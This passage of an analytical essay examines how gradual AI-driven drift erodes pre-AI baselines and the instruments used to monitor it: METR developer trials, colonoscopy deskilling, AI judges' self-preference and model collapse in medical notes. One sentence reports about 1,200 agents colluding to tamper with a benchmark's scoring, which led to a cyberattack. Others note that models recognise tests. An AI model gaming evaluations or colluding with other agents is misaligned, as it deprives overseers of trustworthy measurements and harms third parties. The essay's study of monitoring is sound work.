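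Baumann and Starnini say their success was unsurprising because the agents had no memory and used only the information in the prompt. But deployed agents often remember earlier exchanges and meet situations nobody has listed. Thresholds in human groups may be partly predictable too. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point.

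### From naming games to the open web

A released language model resembles a committed agent in that it keeps its habits until its developer changes it, whatever its readers write in reply. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote about 24% of web pages in August 2026. That is more than the 16% share of committed agents that was enough to tip a network when they were placed at random.

That comparison means very little, however. Agents in a naming game lose points whenever they disagree, but people who read an AI-written page can keep writing as before. The two names in the game are equally good, while people often have reasons to prefer one phrase, source or opinion to another. Flint and colleagues also note that their groups were made up of identical agents in controlled conditions, whereas real populations mix different models and people. About four-fifths of the growth in AI-written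 pages since the end of 2021 came from sites that few others link to. If those sites behave at all like the poorly connected agents in the simulations, the relevant figure would be closer to 35%.

The results probably carry over better to platforms where AI agents deal mainly with each other. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure* warns that language models are still unreliable substitutes for people in social simulations, but agents on such a platform are not simulating people. Large groups of agents already interact this way. According to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 and together tampered with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can evidently coordinate on something nobody asked for, but the incident does not show whether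 a threshold was involved.

No one appears to have measured a threshold in the large-scale drift that deployed AI causes on the web or in institutions. Premise 3 could therefore still be true there, but neither a long run of harmless changes nor an absence of warning signals would establish it. Warning signals are most likely to help with systems that go through many rounds of feedback while conditions change only slightly, such as a recommendation system that retrains every hour. Even then, the people monitoring the system need a record of how it fluctuated when it was healthy.

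## Loss of a human baseline to compare with

A record of how a system behaved when it was healthy helps with visibility (premise 4) as well as early-warning signals, because detecting a change requires something to compare with. Even an excellent instrument is little help if nobody took measurements before AI use spread and nobody now works without AI.

### Two baselines for two questions

In the water supply example, a sealed bottle from the first week would show that the salt had risen by 104 milligrams per litre in a year. It would not show how much of that came from the road, because a dry summer can also make a reservoir saltier. To estimate the road's share, the town could test a similar reservoir with no road beside it. If the salt there had risen by 30 milligrams per litre in the same year, the road probably added about 74.

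A *historical baseline* is a record of how things were before AI use spread. A *comparison baseline* is a present-day group or setting without AI use. An archive of text from 2021 is a historical baseline. It shows how people wrote in 2021, but it cannot show how they would write now without AI, since slang, news and fashions would have changed anyway.

If Y is whatever someone measures, such as an error rate, the two baselines fit together like this:

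$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{now}}^{\text{AI}} - Y_{\text{then}}^{\text{no AI}}}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{Y_{\text{now}}^{\text{AI}} - Y_{\text{now}}^{\text{no AI}}}_{\text{model-induced drift}} + \underbrace{Y_{\text{now}}^{\text{no AI}} - Y_{\text{then}}^{\text{no AI}}}_{\text{outside drift}}$$

A hospital needs its old records to measure the total change in how its patients have done since 2021. To find out whether switching off its AI model would help, it needs present-day patients whom doctors treat without the model. Participants in the NIST workshops reported that many organisations lack even the old records because they never established what normal performance looked like.

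### How METR lost its comparison group

METR's experiments with software developers show how a comparison baseline can disappear. METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers recorded how long each task took, and the tasks without AI were the baseline. Because the assignment was random, the two sets of tasks should have been about equally hard.

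In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see how newer tools had changed the effect. Its 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (early 2025) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
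| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seemed to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, though both later intervals include zero. METR judged the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

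Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so the average saving is 27.5%. The developer doesn't want to do any of those three by hand and leaves them off the list. METR then randomly assigns the other seven to be done with or without AI. Even if the developer times them accurately, the estimated saving is 5%.

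Suppose another developer, who would save 60% on every task, declines to take part. The true average for the two developers is about 44%, but the experiment still gives 5%. Recruiting more people like the first developer would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit.

One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the longest tasks, work without AI would appear faster than it really was, which would further shrink the apparent benefit of AI.

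METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers who would have accepted the inconvenience for more money. The pay cut may therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments, though METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

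The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the published data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. Developers could evidently tell to some extent where AI would help, which supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have shown larger time savings. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the cases with the largest gains in the data. These assumptions favour a high figure, but even 20% could be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20.

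Taken alone, the 4% for new developers understates how much AI had changed programming, since some programmers would no longer do half their work without it. This error gets worse as AI use spreads, because the people who have changed their work the most are the least willing to go back to the old way for an experiment. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases where drift is largest.

Other evidence can fill some of the gap. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. But in the early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR could measure that error only because it still had a working comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell whether people's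 estimates have become more accurate since.

Comparing current output with historical records gives yet another answer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much and does as much as it used to, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The old records are sound, but AI may have changed how many lines people write for the same task.

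### Baselines that move

Other researchers besides METR have had trouble with comparison groups. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run controlled studies of how access to AI affects human performance. One pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a group "without AI" always has some technology, and a study's result depends on which. Another said that if a study were repeated with the same people six months later, the results would be hard to compare with the original because the participants would have become more familiar with language models.

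This researcher also warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices how much has changed. Suppose a team runs a study every year to compare people who use the newest AI with people who use the previous year's. If each study finds a 10% gain, the total gain after five years is 61%, but no single study shows more than 10%.

People can make this mistake without any instrument. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock shrinks by 3% a year, three scientists with successive 20-year careers each see a loss of about 46%, but over the whole 60 years the stock shrinks by about 84%.

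AI can shift the baseline in much less than a career. A teacher who started work in 2024 has never marked essays from a class without access to chatbots, and may think of current essays as normal student writing. Old essays could correct that impression if the school kept them. Pauly likewise wanted scientists to use old accounts of what the sea once contained.

Existing records of human performance may not be good enough to serve as a baseline. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. It concluded that their methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

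### Doctors who have worked with AI

A comparison group can also lose its value even if everyone stays in it, because AI may change how people work when they are not using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

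In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, whether the system was on or off depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
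|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The apparent effect of AI depends on the baseline. The detection rate with AI was about 3 points higher than in examinations without AI in the same months, but about 3 points lower than in the old records. Either difference could be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in unaided detection was statistically significant. If that fall reflects a loss of skill, AI could look helpful in the same-month comparison even though doctors were finding adenomas in fewer patients than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors who used AI also did the examinations without it.

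The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

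Roughly two-thirds of the overall fall also came from the 5 women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men dropped by 2.9 points, small enough to be chance. Unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own, and the centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls.

A group of similar centres that had not adopted AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of the suspension of screening, which would have affected those centres too. The study had a historical baseline, but its only present-day comparison was with the same doctors on other days.

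Other evidence on lost skill is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance declined after they used AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a different colonoscopy study as a reassuring sign that doctors may learn from the system instead. Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments, which avoid the Polish study's problem with changing conditions. In one experiment, participants who had answered all three preliminary questions correctly solved 78% of the later test problems if they had then worked with AI, compared with 85% in the control group. This makes some loss of unaided performance more plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced doctors lose skills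 over months.

### Text that people may not have written

Researchers who study language have a similar problem with written text. The wordfreq project estimated how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, from sources such as Wikipedia, books, news and the web, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*. In 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, decided to stop updating it and leave the data as it stood in 2021. One reason was AI-generated text. Speer, in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, doubted that anyone has "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". Other reasons were that Reddit had stopped giving its archives away, X no longer made its data available, and Speer did not want to do work that could benefit generative AI.

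Subtracting AI text from word counts can give a badly wrong human baseline if the estimate of AI's share is slightly off. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and AI uses it 300 times. If AI writes 33% of the text, the word appears about 106 times per million overall. A researcher who knows AI's rate and exact share can work backwards to the human rate of 10. But if the researcher puts the share at 30%, the same calculation gives about 22, more than twice the true figure. Estimates of the AI share of web pages vary by far more than 3 percentage points.

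Speech looks like a better source, because people who talk without a script must choose the words themselves. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared about 11 million words of conversation from podcasts recorded mostly in 2019–2021 with a similar amount from 2023–2025. Of the 20 words in the recordings that language models are known to overuse, 14 had become more common and six less common, and the overall increase was statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no significant overall change. Anderson and colleagues still could not tell whether AI had caused the increase or the language was changing anyway, because their baseline was older speech rather than speech from the same years in an English-speaking world without ChatGPT.

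Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to estimate that missing baseline. For a word such as "delve", which ChatGPT used to favour, they combined other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They used the combination's later frequency to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. In unscripted science and technology podcasts, people used "delve" about 44% more than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Its use later fell to about 15% below the estimate, as the word became known as a sign of AI writing.

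This method, called synthetic control, can turn old records into a comparison baseline, but only while enough words remain that AI has not affected. Yakura and colleagues left out words similar in meaning to the ones they were studying, since ChatGPT was likely to have changed their use as well. If AI came to influence most of the vocabulary, few words would be left to build the baseline from.

### Which baselines have to start early

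People who think gradual drift is manageable can reply that all these baselines can be protected or replaced. That is partly true, but it depends on when the work of protecting or replacing them starts.

A sealed archive has to contain material from before AI use spread. For text this is fairly easy, because dated copies of old web pages already exist and the last version of wordfreq is still available. Skills are harder to archive. Nobody can find out how well a hospital's doctors performed without AI in 2021 unless someone measured it then, and an archive contains only what people thought worth recording. The Polish centres, for instance, had no data on how long each examination took. Routine registries help because they collect data whether or not anyone foresees a question about AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, for example,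 uses a quality measure from Norway's national registry of endoscopies.

A staggered roll-out, in which some places get a system later than others, has to start when adoption does. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this an underused opportunity, since companies often release products in phases anyway. In the United States, the Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with an AI device for colonoscopy, and researchers compared them with 97 control facilities. The device raised detection rates at every skill level, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). The control doctors worked at other facilities, so their exposure to the device is much less likely to explain the difference than it would be in the Polish data.

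A staggered roll-out provides a comparison only until the last group gets the system. A six-month delay is too short to detect a loss of skill that takes three years to develop. The method is also hard to use with chatbots, because anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT from the start.

METR is considering fixed-task experiments as an alternative design, in which researchers choose the tasks so that developers cannot hold back the ones AI does best. These experiments can begin after people have adopted AI, but by then the people who do the tasks without AI may have relied on it for years. Suppose a task took 10 hours before AI, and now takes 8 hours with AI and 12 without it because people are out of practice. The measured time saving would be a third, but the saving compared with the old way of working is only a fifth. Loss of skill therefore makes AI look more useful, which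 is the opposite of the effect that selection had in METR's study.

Researchers can also pay people to work without AI. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, but expects such trials to get more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers that weak evidence.

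Paying people does not guarantee that they comply. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group used AI anyway, and that the share using AI was only about 70 percentage points higher in the treatment group. If AI raised users' scores by 10 points, the groups' average scores would differ by only about 7. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference by 0.7, provided they know who used AI. They can also supply computers that block AI websites, or ask people after the study whether they cheated, with no penalty for admitting it, as some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed.

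### Keeping a group without AI

An organisation can keep a permanent comparison group by withholding a system from some people at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. Doctors treat most patients using the score but treat a *holdout set* without it, and developers use the holdout patients' records to update the model. In the readmission example, the holdout patients would show how many people return to hospital when the score has not led to follow-up.

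The holdout patients lose whatever benefit the score brings, while too small a group makes the updated score less accurate for everyone else. As a simple illustration, suppose each of n holdout patients costs one unit of lost benefit, and errors in the score cost each of N patients 1/√n units. Then the total cost and the best size of the group are

$$C(n) = n + \frac{N}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n^* = \left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^{2/3}$$

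The best holdout for 1,000 patients has about 63 people, or 6.3%. For a million patients, it has about 6,300, or 0.63%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that costs for N patients can grow this slowly, in proportion to N^(2/3), and argue that no other approach generally does better. A large health system could therefore keep a comparison baseline at a fairly small cost per patient.

The holdout must also be kept separate from the AI's influence. If the same doctors treat both groups, they may learn from the score which symptoms to worry about and apply that knowledge to the holdout patients, or they may lose the habit of judging risk for themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation according to how effects spread. A hospital system might therefore withhold the score from whole hospitals instead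 of individual patients. But there are fewer hospitals than patients, so chance differences between hospitals matter more, and patients and staff still move from one hospital to another.

For language, even a whole city may be too small a unit of comparison. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each object. When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People who pick up words this way also talk to people who have never used a chatbot.

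Suppose people used a certain word 10 times per million words before AI. Now people who use AI say it 15 times, and people who don't say it 13 times because they hear it from the others. The two groups differ by only 2, although the word's use has risen by 5 among AI users. When a few control participants use AI despite the rules, researchers can correct for it by dividing by the difference in AI use between the groups. That correction would not help here, because nobody in the group without AI has used it. If the people without AI eventually say the word 15 times too, the difference between the groups will be zero, and only records from before AI will show that anything has changed.

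## Drift that alters the instruments used to measure it

Old records reveal a change only if people judge old and new material by the same standard. A *measuring instrument* is anything that produces the readings used in monitoring, such as human raters, AI judges, detectors, metrics and surveys. Many of these are part of the environment that AI is changing. Raters may read AI text every day, and AI judges learn from web text, a growing share of which comes from AI. If drift changes an instrument along with the thing it measures, the readings can stay level while the problem grows. Premise 4 (visibility) then fails even though somebody is measuring the right thing.

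### One reading and two unknowns

Suppose a company pays raters to check a sample of its chatbot's answers for medical advice with no basis. At first 10% of the answers contain such advice and the raters catch 80% of those, so they report 8%. Two years later 20% of the answers contain it. By then the raters have read thousands of these answers, and many now seem normal to them, so they catch only 40% and again report 8%.

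If p is the share of outputs with the fault and s is the share of faults that the raters catch, then, leaving out false alarms,

$$\text{reading} = p \times s$$

A reading of 8% fits 10% × 80%, 20% × 40% and 40% × 20% equally well. Checking more answers would make the 8% more precise without showing which product is correct. A rater whose standards had stayed the same would have reported 16% the second time. Raters' standards can change without anyone deciding that they should, whereas the technician in the water supply example chose to recalibrate the meter every Monday.

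The company can get the missing information by keeping some answers from the first year and mixing them, unmarked, into the raters' current work. The raters would now report 4% for the old answers (10% × 40%) and 8% for the new ones, which shows that the fault has become twice as common. They reported 8% for the same answers two years earlier, so they now catch half as many faults as they used to. A fixed set of test items like this is called an *anchor*, and so is a frozen rater.

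A small anchor is enough to detect a large loss. By the formula used earlier for failure rates, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% takes about 20 known faults per period, and a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090. Slow changes in an instrument are therefore hard to detect, as other slow changes are, because small differences require large samples.

### Older versions of the problem

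Campbell and Stanley described this problem for education researchers in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), where they listed "instrumentation" among the things that can invalidate an experiment. The term covers spring scales that stretch with use as well as observers who become tired or more skilled. If a teacher grades one set of essays before a course and another after it, a change in the teacher's standards can look like a change in the students. Campbell and Stanley suggested shuffling the two sets together and grading them without knowing which set each essay came from, as the company does with its old answers.

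Health researchers have a similar problem with surveys, called response shift, because illness can change what patients mean by their answers. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rates chronic pain at 7 out of 10 and, after having a kidney stone, rates the same pain at 5. People may also change whom they compare themselves with. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, describes a study in which patients with cancer changed their point of comparison in 44% of repeated answers.

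The term "response shift" dates from 1979, according to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. Howard and colleagues had studied a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate both their current and their earlier dogmatism after the course, so that both ratings use the same standard. The then-test depends on memory, since a patient, for example, can't feel last year's pain again in order to re-rate it. A chatbot company has less need to rely on memory because it can store last year's answers and have them rated again.

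Response shift is common but usually small. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. Of these, 130 detected some response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 individual tests did. Where people's standards had moved, they had typically moved by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If faults vary in severity along a bell curve, and raters raise their threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation, the share they catch falls from 80% to about 72%. That would hide a rise in the fault rate from 10% to 11%. To hide a doubling, the chatbot raters' threshold would have to move more than four times as far.

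Laboratory experiments show that people's standards can shift when the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For about half the students, the researchers reduced the share of dots from the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent or offered them money for consistency. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were ethical.

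The chatbot raters have the opposite problem, because the fault they look for becomes more common. Levari and colleagues tested this with another 22 students by increasing the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. The students' idea of blue narrowed, so they rejected some dots they had previously called blue. Most of the change affected colours in the middle of the range, which suggests that raters would start to overlook borderline faults before blatant ones.

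It made no significant difference whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once, which complicates the idea that people are deceived because change is gradual. In both cases, the students had no fixed example of blue to compare with.

Telling people the right answer can reverse the direction in which their standards drift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and told participants after each answer whether they were correct. As blue dots became rarer, participants given feedback called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, while people without feedback called more of them blue. The study did not test a target that becomes more common, so it does not show how feedback would affect the chatbot raters. A company could also only give raters feedback on answers whose faults it already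 knew about.

### Medical records written by AI

Automatic quality metrics can mislead when the text they measure changes, even though the metrics themselves stay the same. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI models write the medical records that later models learn from. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on real notes from a collection of 790 clinical documents. They then had it write new notes and trained the next model only on those. They did this for four generations, starting from the same original GPT-2 each time so that any decline would come from the data.

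The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Notes | Perplexity on real notes | Different medical terms | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 17 | 656 | 0.042 |
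| Generation 1 | 81 | 464 | 0.070 |
| Generation 2 | 214 | 379 | 0.040 |
| Generation 3 | 440 | 303 | 0.026 |
| Generation 4 | 787 | 222 | 0.020 |

After one generation, lexical diversity was much higher than in the real notes, and medical terms made up a slightly larger share of the text. Anyone tracking only those two metrics would have recorded an improvement, although perplexity had more than quadrupled and 29% of the medical terms had disappeared. Lexical diversity probably rose partly because the published figures imply about 40% fewer words, and a shorter text repeats fewer words.

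The number of different words gave opposite signals in two branches of medicine. In radiology reports, it fell from 12,078 to about 200 by the fourth generation, a clear warning sign. In a separate experiment with eye clinic notes and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, it rose from 11,195 to 37,456, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that doctors use to tell types of glaucoma apart became 78.5% less frequent. A team watching for the shrinking vocabulary seen in radiology would have thought the eye clinic notes were getting richer.

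The models also became very good at predicting their own output. In an experiment with 5,000 radiology reports per generation, the last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on text it had written and 212 on real reports. A team that tests each new model on a held-back part of its latest training data would probably get a perplexity much closer to 1.08 than to 212, and would conclude that the model was excellent.

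The decline occurred even with real X-ray images. He and colleagues trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained each successor on the same images paired with the previous model's reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the patient had a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3% in four generations. By then fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. Their average length had stayed at about 68 words, so checking length would not have revealed the problem. The paper's figures for collapsed lungs conflict. Detection fell to 30% in one analysis, but in another the model reported the condition in 95% of all images. The direction of the overall result is therefore more certain than its size.

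Doctors did notice the decline. Two physicians edited 100 hospital discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text in summaries from the first generation, which was trained on real summaries, 65% in those from the second, and an average of about 88% in those from the third and fourth.

These experiments used small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and replaced all the real text with synthetic text in every generation. A hospital that retrained a model would still have its old notes, and its staff would correct at least some of the drafts. According to He and colleagues, contamination in practice may be more gradual. Their results are better evidence of how metrics can mislead than of how quickly hospital records will get worse.

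The most effective remedy was to keep adding real data. After four generations, perplexity on real radiology reports was 212 with no real data in the mix, 8.2 with 25% and 6.2 with 75%, compared with about 5.4 for the first model. Adding more synthetic reports instead, up to five times as many, made perplexity worse (347).

He and colleagues also tried quality filtering, which keeps the synthetic reports most like real ones and favours unusual real reports. At 25% real data, filtering reduced perplexity only from 8.2 to 8.1. It raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, but the first model had used thousands. A quarter of real data therefore appears to repair nearly all the damage when measured by perplexity, but almost none when measured by vocabulary. Filtering helped more with synthetic X-ray images, where 25% real data with filtering did nearly as well as 50% without it.

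Both remedies require the hospital to know which records are real. He and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals permanently label AI-generated content in patients' files.

### Human raters and AI judges

People who check AI output can drift towards it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotations from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, and each could receive any of 20 labels. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by an AI model.

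The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score was 0.47 when the workers had labelled the quotations on their own and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the change in the workers' labels. GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community, since the number of quotations in which workers found people basing their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 without suggestions to 19 with them.

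The usual checks on raters would not have caught this. The workers with suggestions felt more confident and failed test questions about as often as the others. They also agreed with each other more, which researchers usually take as a sign that ratings are reliable. All five workers endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

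Schroeder and colleagues showed workers AI suggestions during the task, which is a much more direct influence than months of reading AI text. The workers were not experts, and experts might have resisted the suggestions more. The experiment shows how far an instrument can move towards the system it measures, but not that raters' standards slip slowly, as assumed in the chatbot example.

Many companies and researchers now use AI models to judge AI output because people cannot read enough of it. These judges tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed this bias. Because the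 comparison is between rankings of the same answer, a model could not appear biased just because it wrote well.

Giving the judges a list of criteria did not remove the bias, and revealing the authors' names reduced it only slightly. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured other models that behaved like them. The effect is not universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points in win rate, but a Qwen judge disfavoured its own family by 2.8 points.

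These studies measured bias at one time, not over years. Such bias is a danger for monitoring because a change in the text can raise a judge's scores without any gain in quality. If a hospital switches to a chatbot from the same company as its AI judge, the chatbot's ratings may go up even if patients get the same advice. If chatbots start to give longer answers, a judge biased toward length will give them higher scores, which will look like progress. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions.

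Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which weakens tests of their behaviour, but nobody has shown that drift causes this recognition.

### Detectors and surveys

AI-text detectors face change from two directions, because new models write differently and people pick up habits from AI. Suppose a detector caught 72% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones when it was new, roughly like the open detector in the Pew study, and now flags 18% of all pages. The true share of AI pages then depends on whether those two rates still hold:

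| Situation | AI pages caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | True AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates still hold | 72% | 1% | 24% |
| New models are harder to detect | 50% | 1% | 35% |
| People write more like AI | 72% | 5% | 19% |

Researchers can update the first rate by collecting text from the latest models. The second is harder to update because they need recent text that they know people wrote without AI. Visokay and colleagues use pages from before 2022, which works well as long as people still write much as they did then. Yakura and colleagues found that podcast speakers picked up "delve", which suggests that this assumption will weaken, at least for some words.

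*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of text instead of judging individual pages. It uses the variety of words, the share of rare phrases and how much the predictions of three small language models differ on the text. It then measures how far these scores are from those of a reference sample written before generative AI was common. The tool still ranked collections by how much AI text they contained when the researchers tested it on model families they had left out while setting it up. This is encouraging for dealing with new models, although the tests were small and mostly used weak generators.

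The reference sample provides a fixed point of comparison, but it has to be used carefully. With a simple threshold, the tool raised about four times as many false alarms as Myakala and colleagues had intended. They brought the rate close to the target by setting the threshold on a separate pool of clean text. But the score measures distance from older writing, so it could also rise because writing has changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

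Online surveys can give misleading results if AI systems answer them. Researchers have long had to remove careless respondents. Lyu and colleagues, for example, recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and excluded three who rarely answered at a normal speed and five who gave the same answer to every dot in at least one part of the test. A program that answered at a human pace and varied its answers would pass both checks.

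Suppose 50% of people are satisfied with a public service, and a yearly online survey reports this correctly. A few years later, AI systems fill in a fifth of the forms, and 80% of those forms express satisfaction. If the survey still reports 50%, real satisfaction has dropped to 42.5%. A larger online sample would contain the same share of AI-completed forms, but in-person interviews would probably reveal the drop.

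### Whether such drift can be invisible in principle

If AI changes every instrument, including people's own sense of what is normal, a single reading can't reveal the change, since 8% fits any number of combinations. But a second reading can often tell those combinations apart, sometimes even without an anchor.

Suppose two raters independently check the same 1,000 chatbot answers. At first 100 answers have the fault and each rater catches 80. If their misses are unrelated, both catch the same 64. Later, 200 answers have the fault and each rater still catches 80, but now they have only 32 in common. Each rater's own count has stayed the same while the overlap has halved. The total can be estimated as

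$$\text{total faults} \approx \frac{\text{caught by A} \times \text{caught by B}}{\text{caught by both}}$$

This gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 for the first period and 80 × 80 / 32 = 200 for the second. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area from how many they catch twice.

The method fails if the raters miss the same faults for the same reason. If reading AI text has led both to accept the same 120 bad answers, they will both catch the same 80, and the formula will give a total of 80 instead of 200. Even without AI influence, obvious faults are easier for both raters to catch, which makes the estimate too low. Schroeder and colleagues found that AI suggestions made the workers agree more, so a rise in agreement can mean that the raters have lost their independence.

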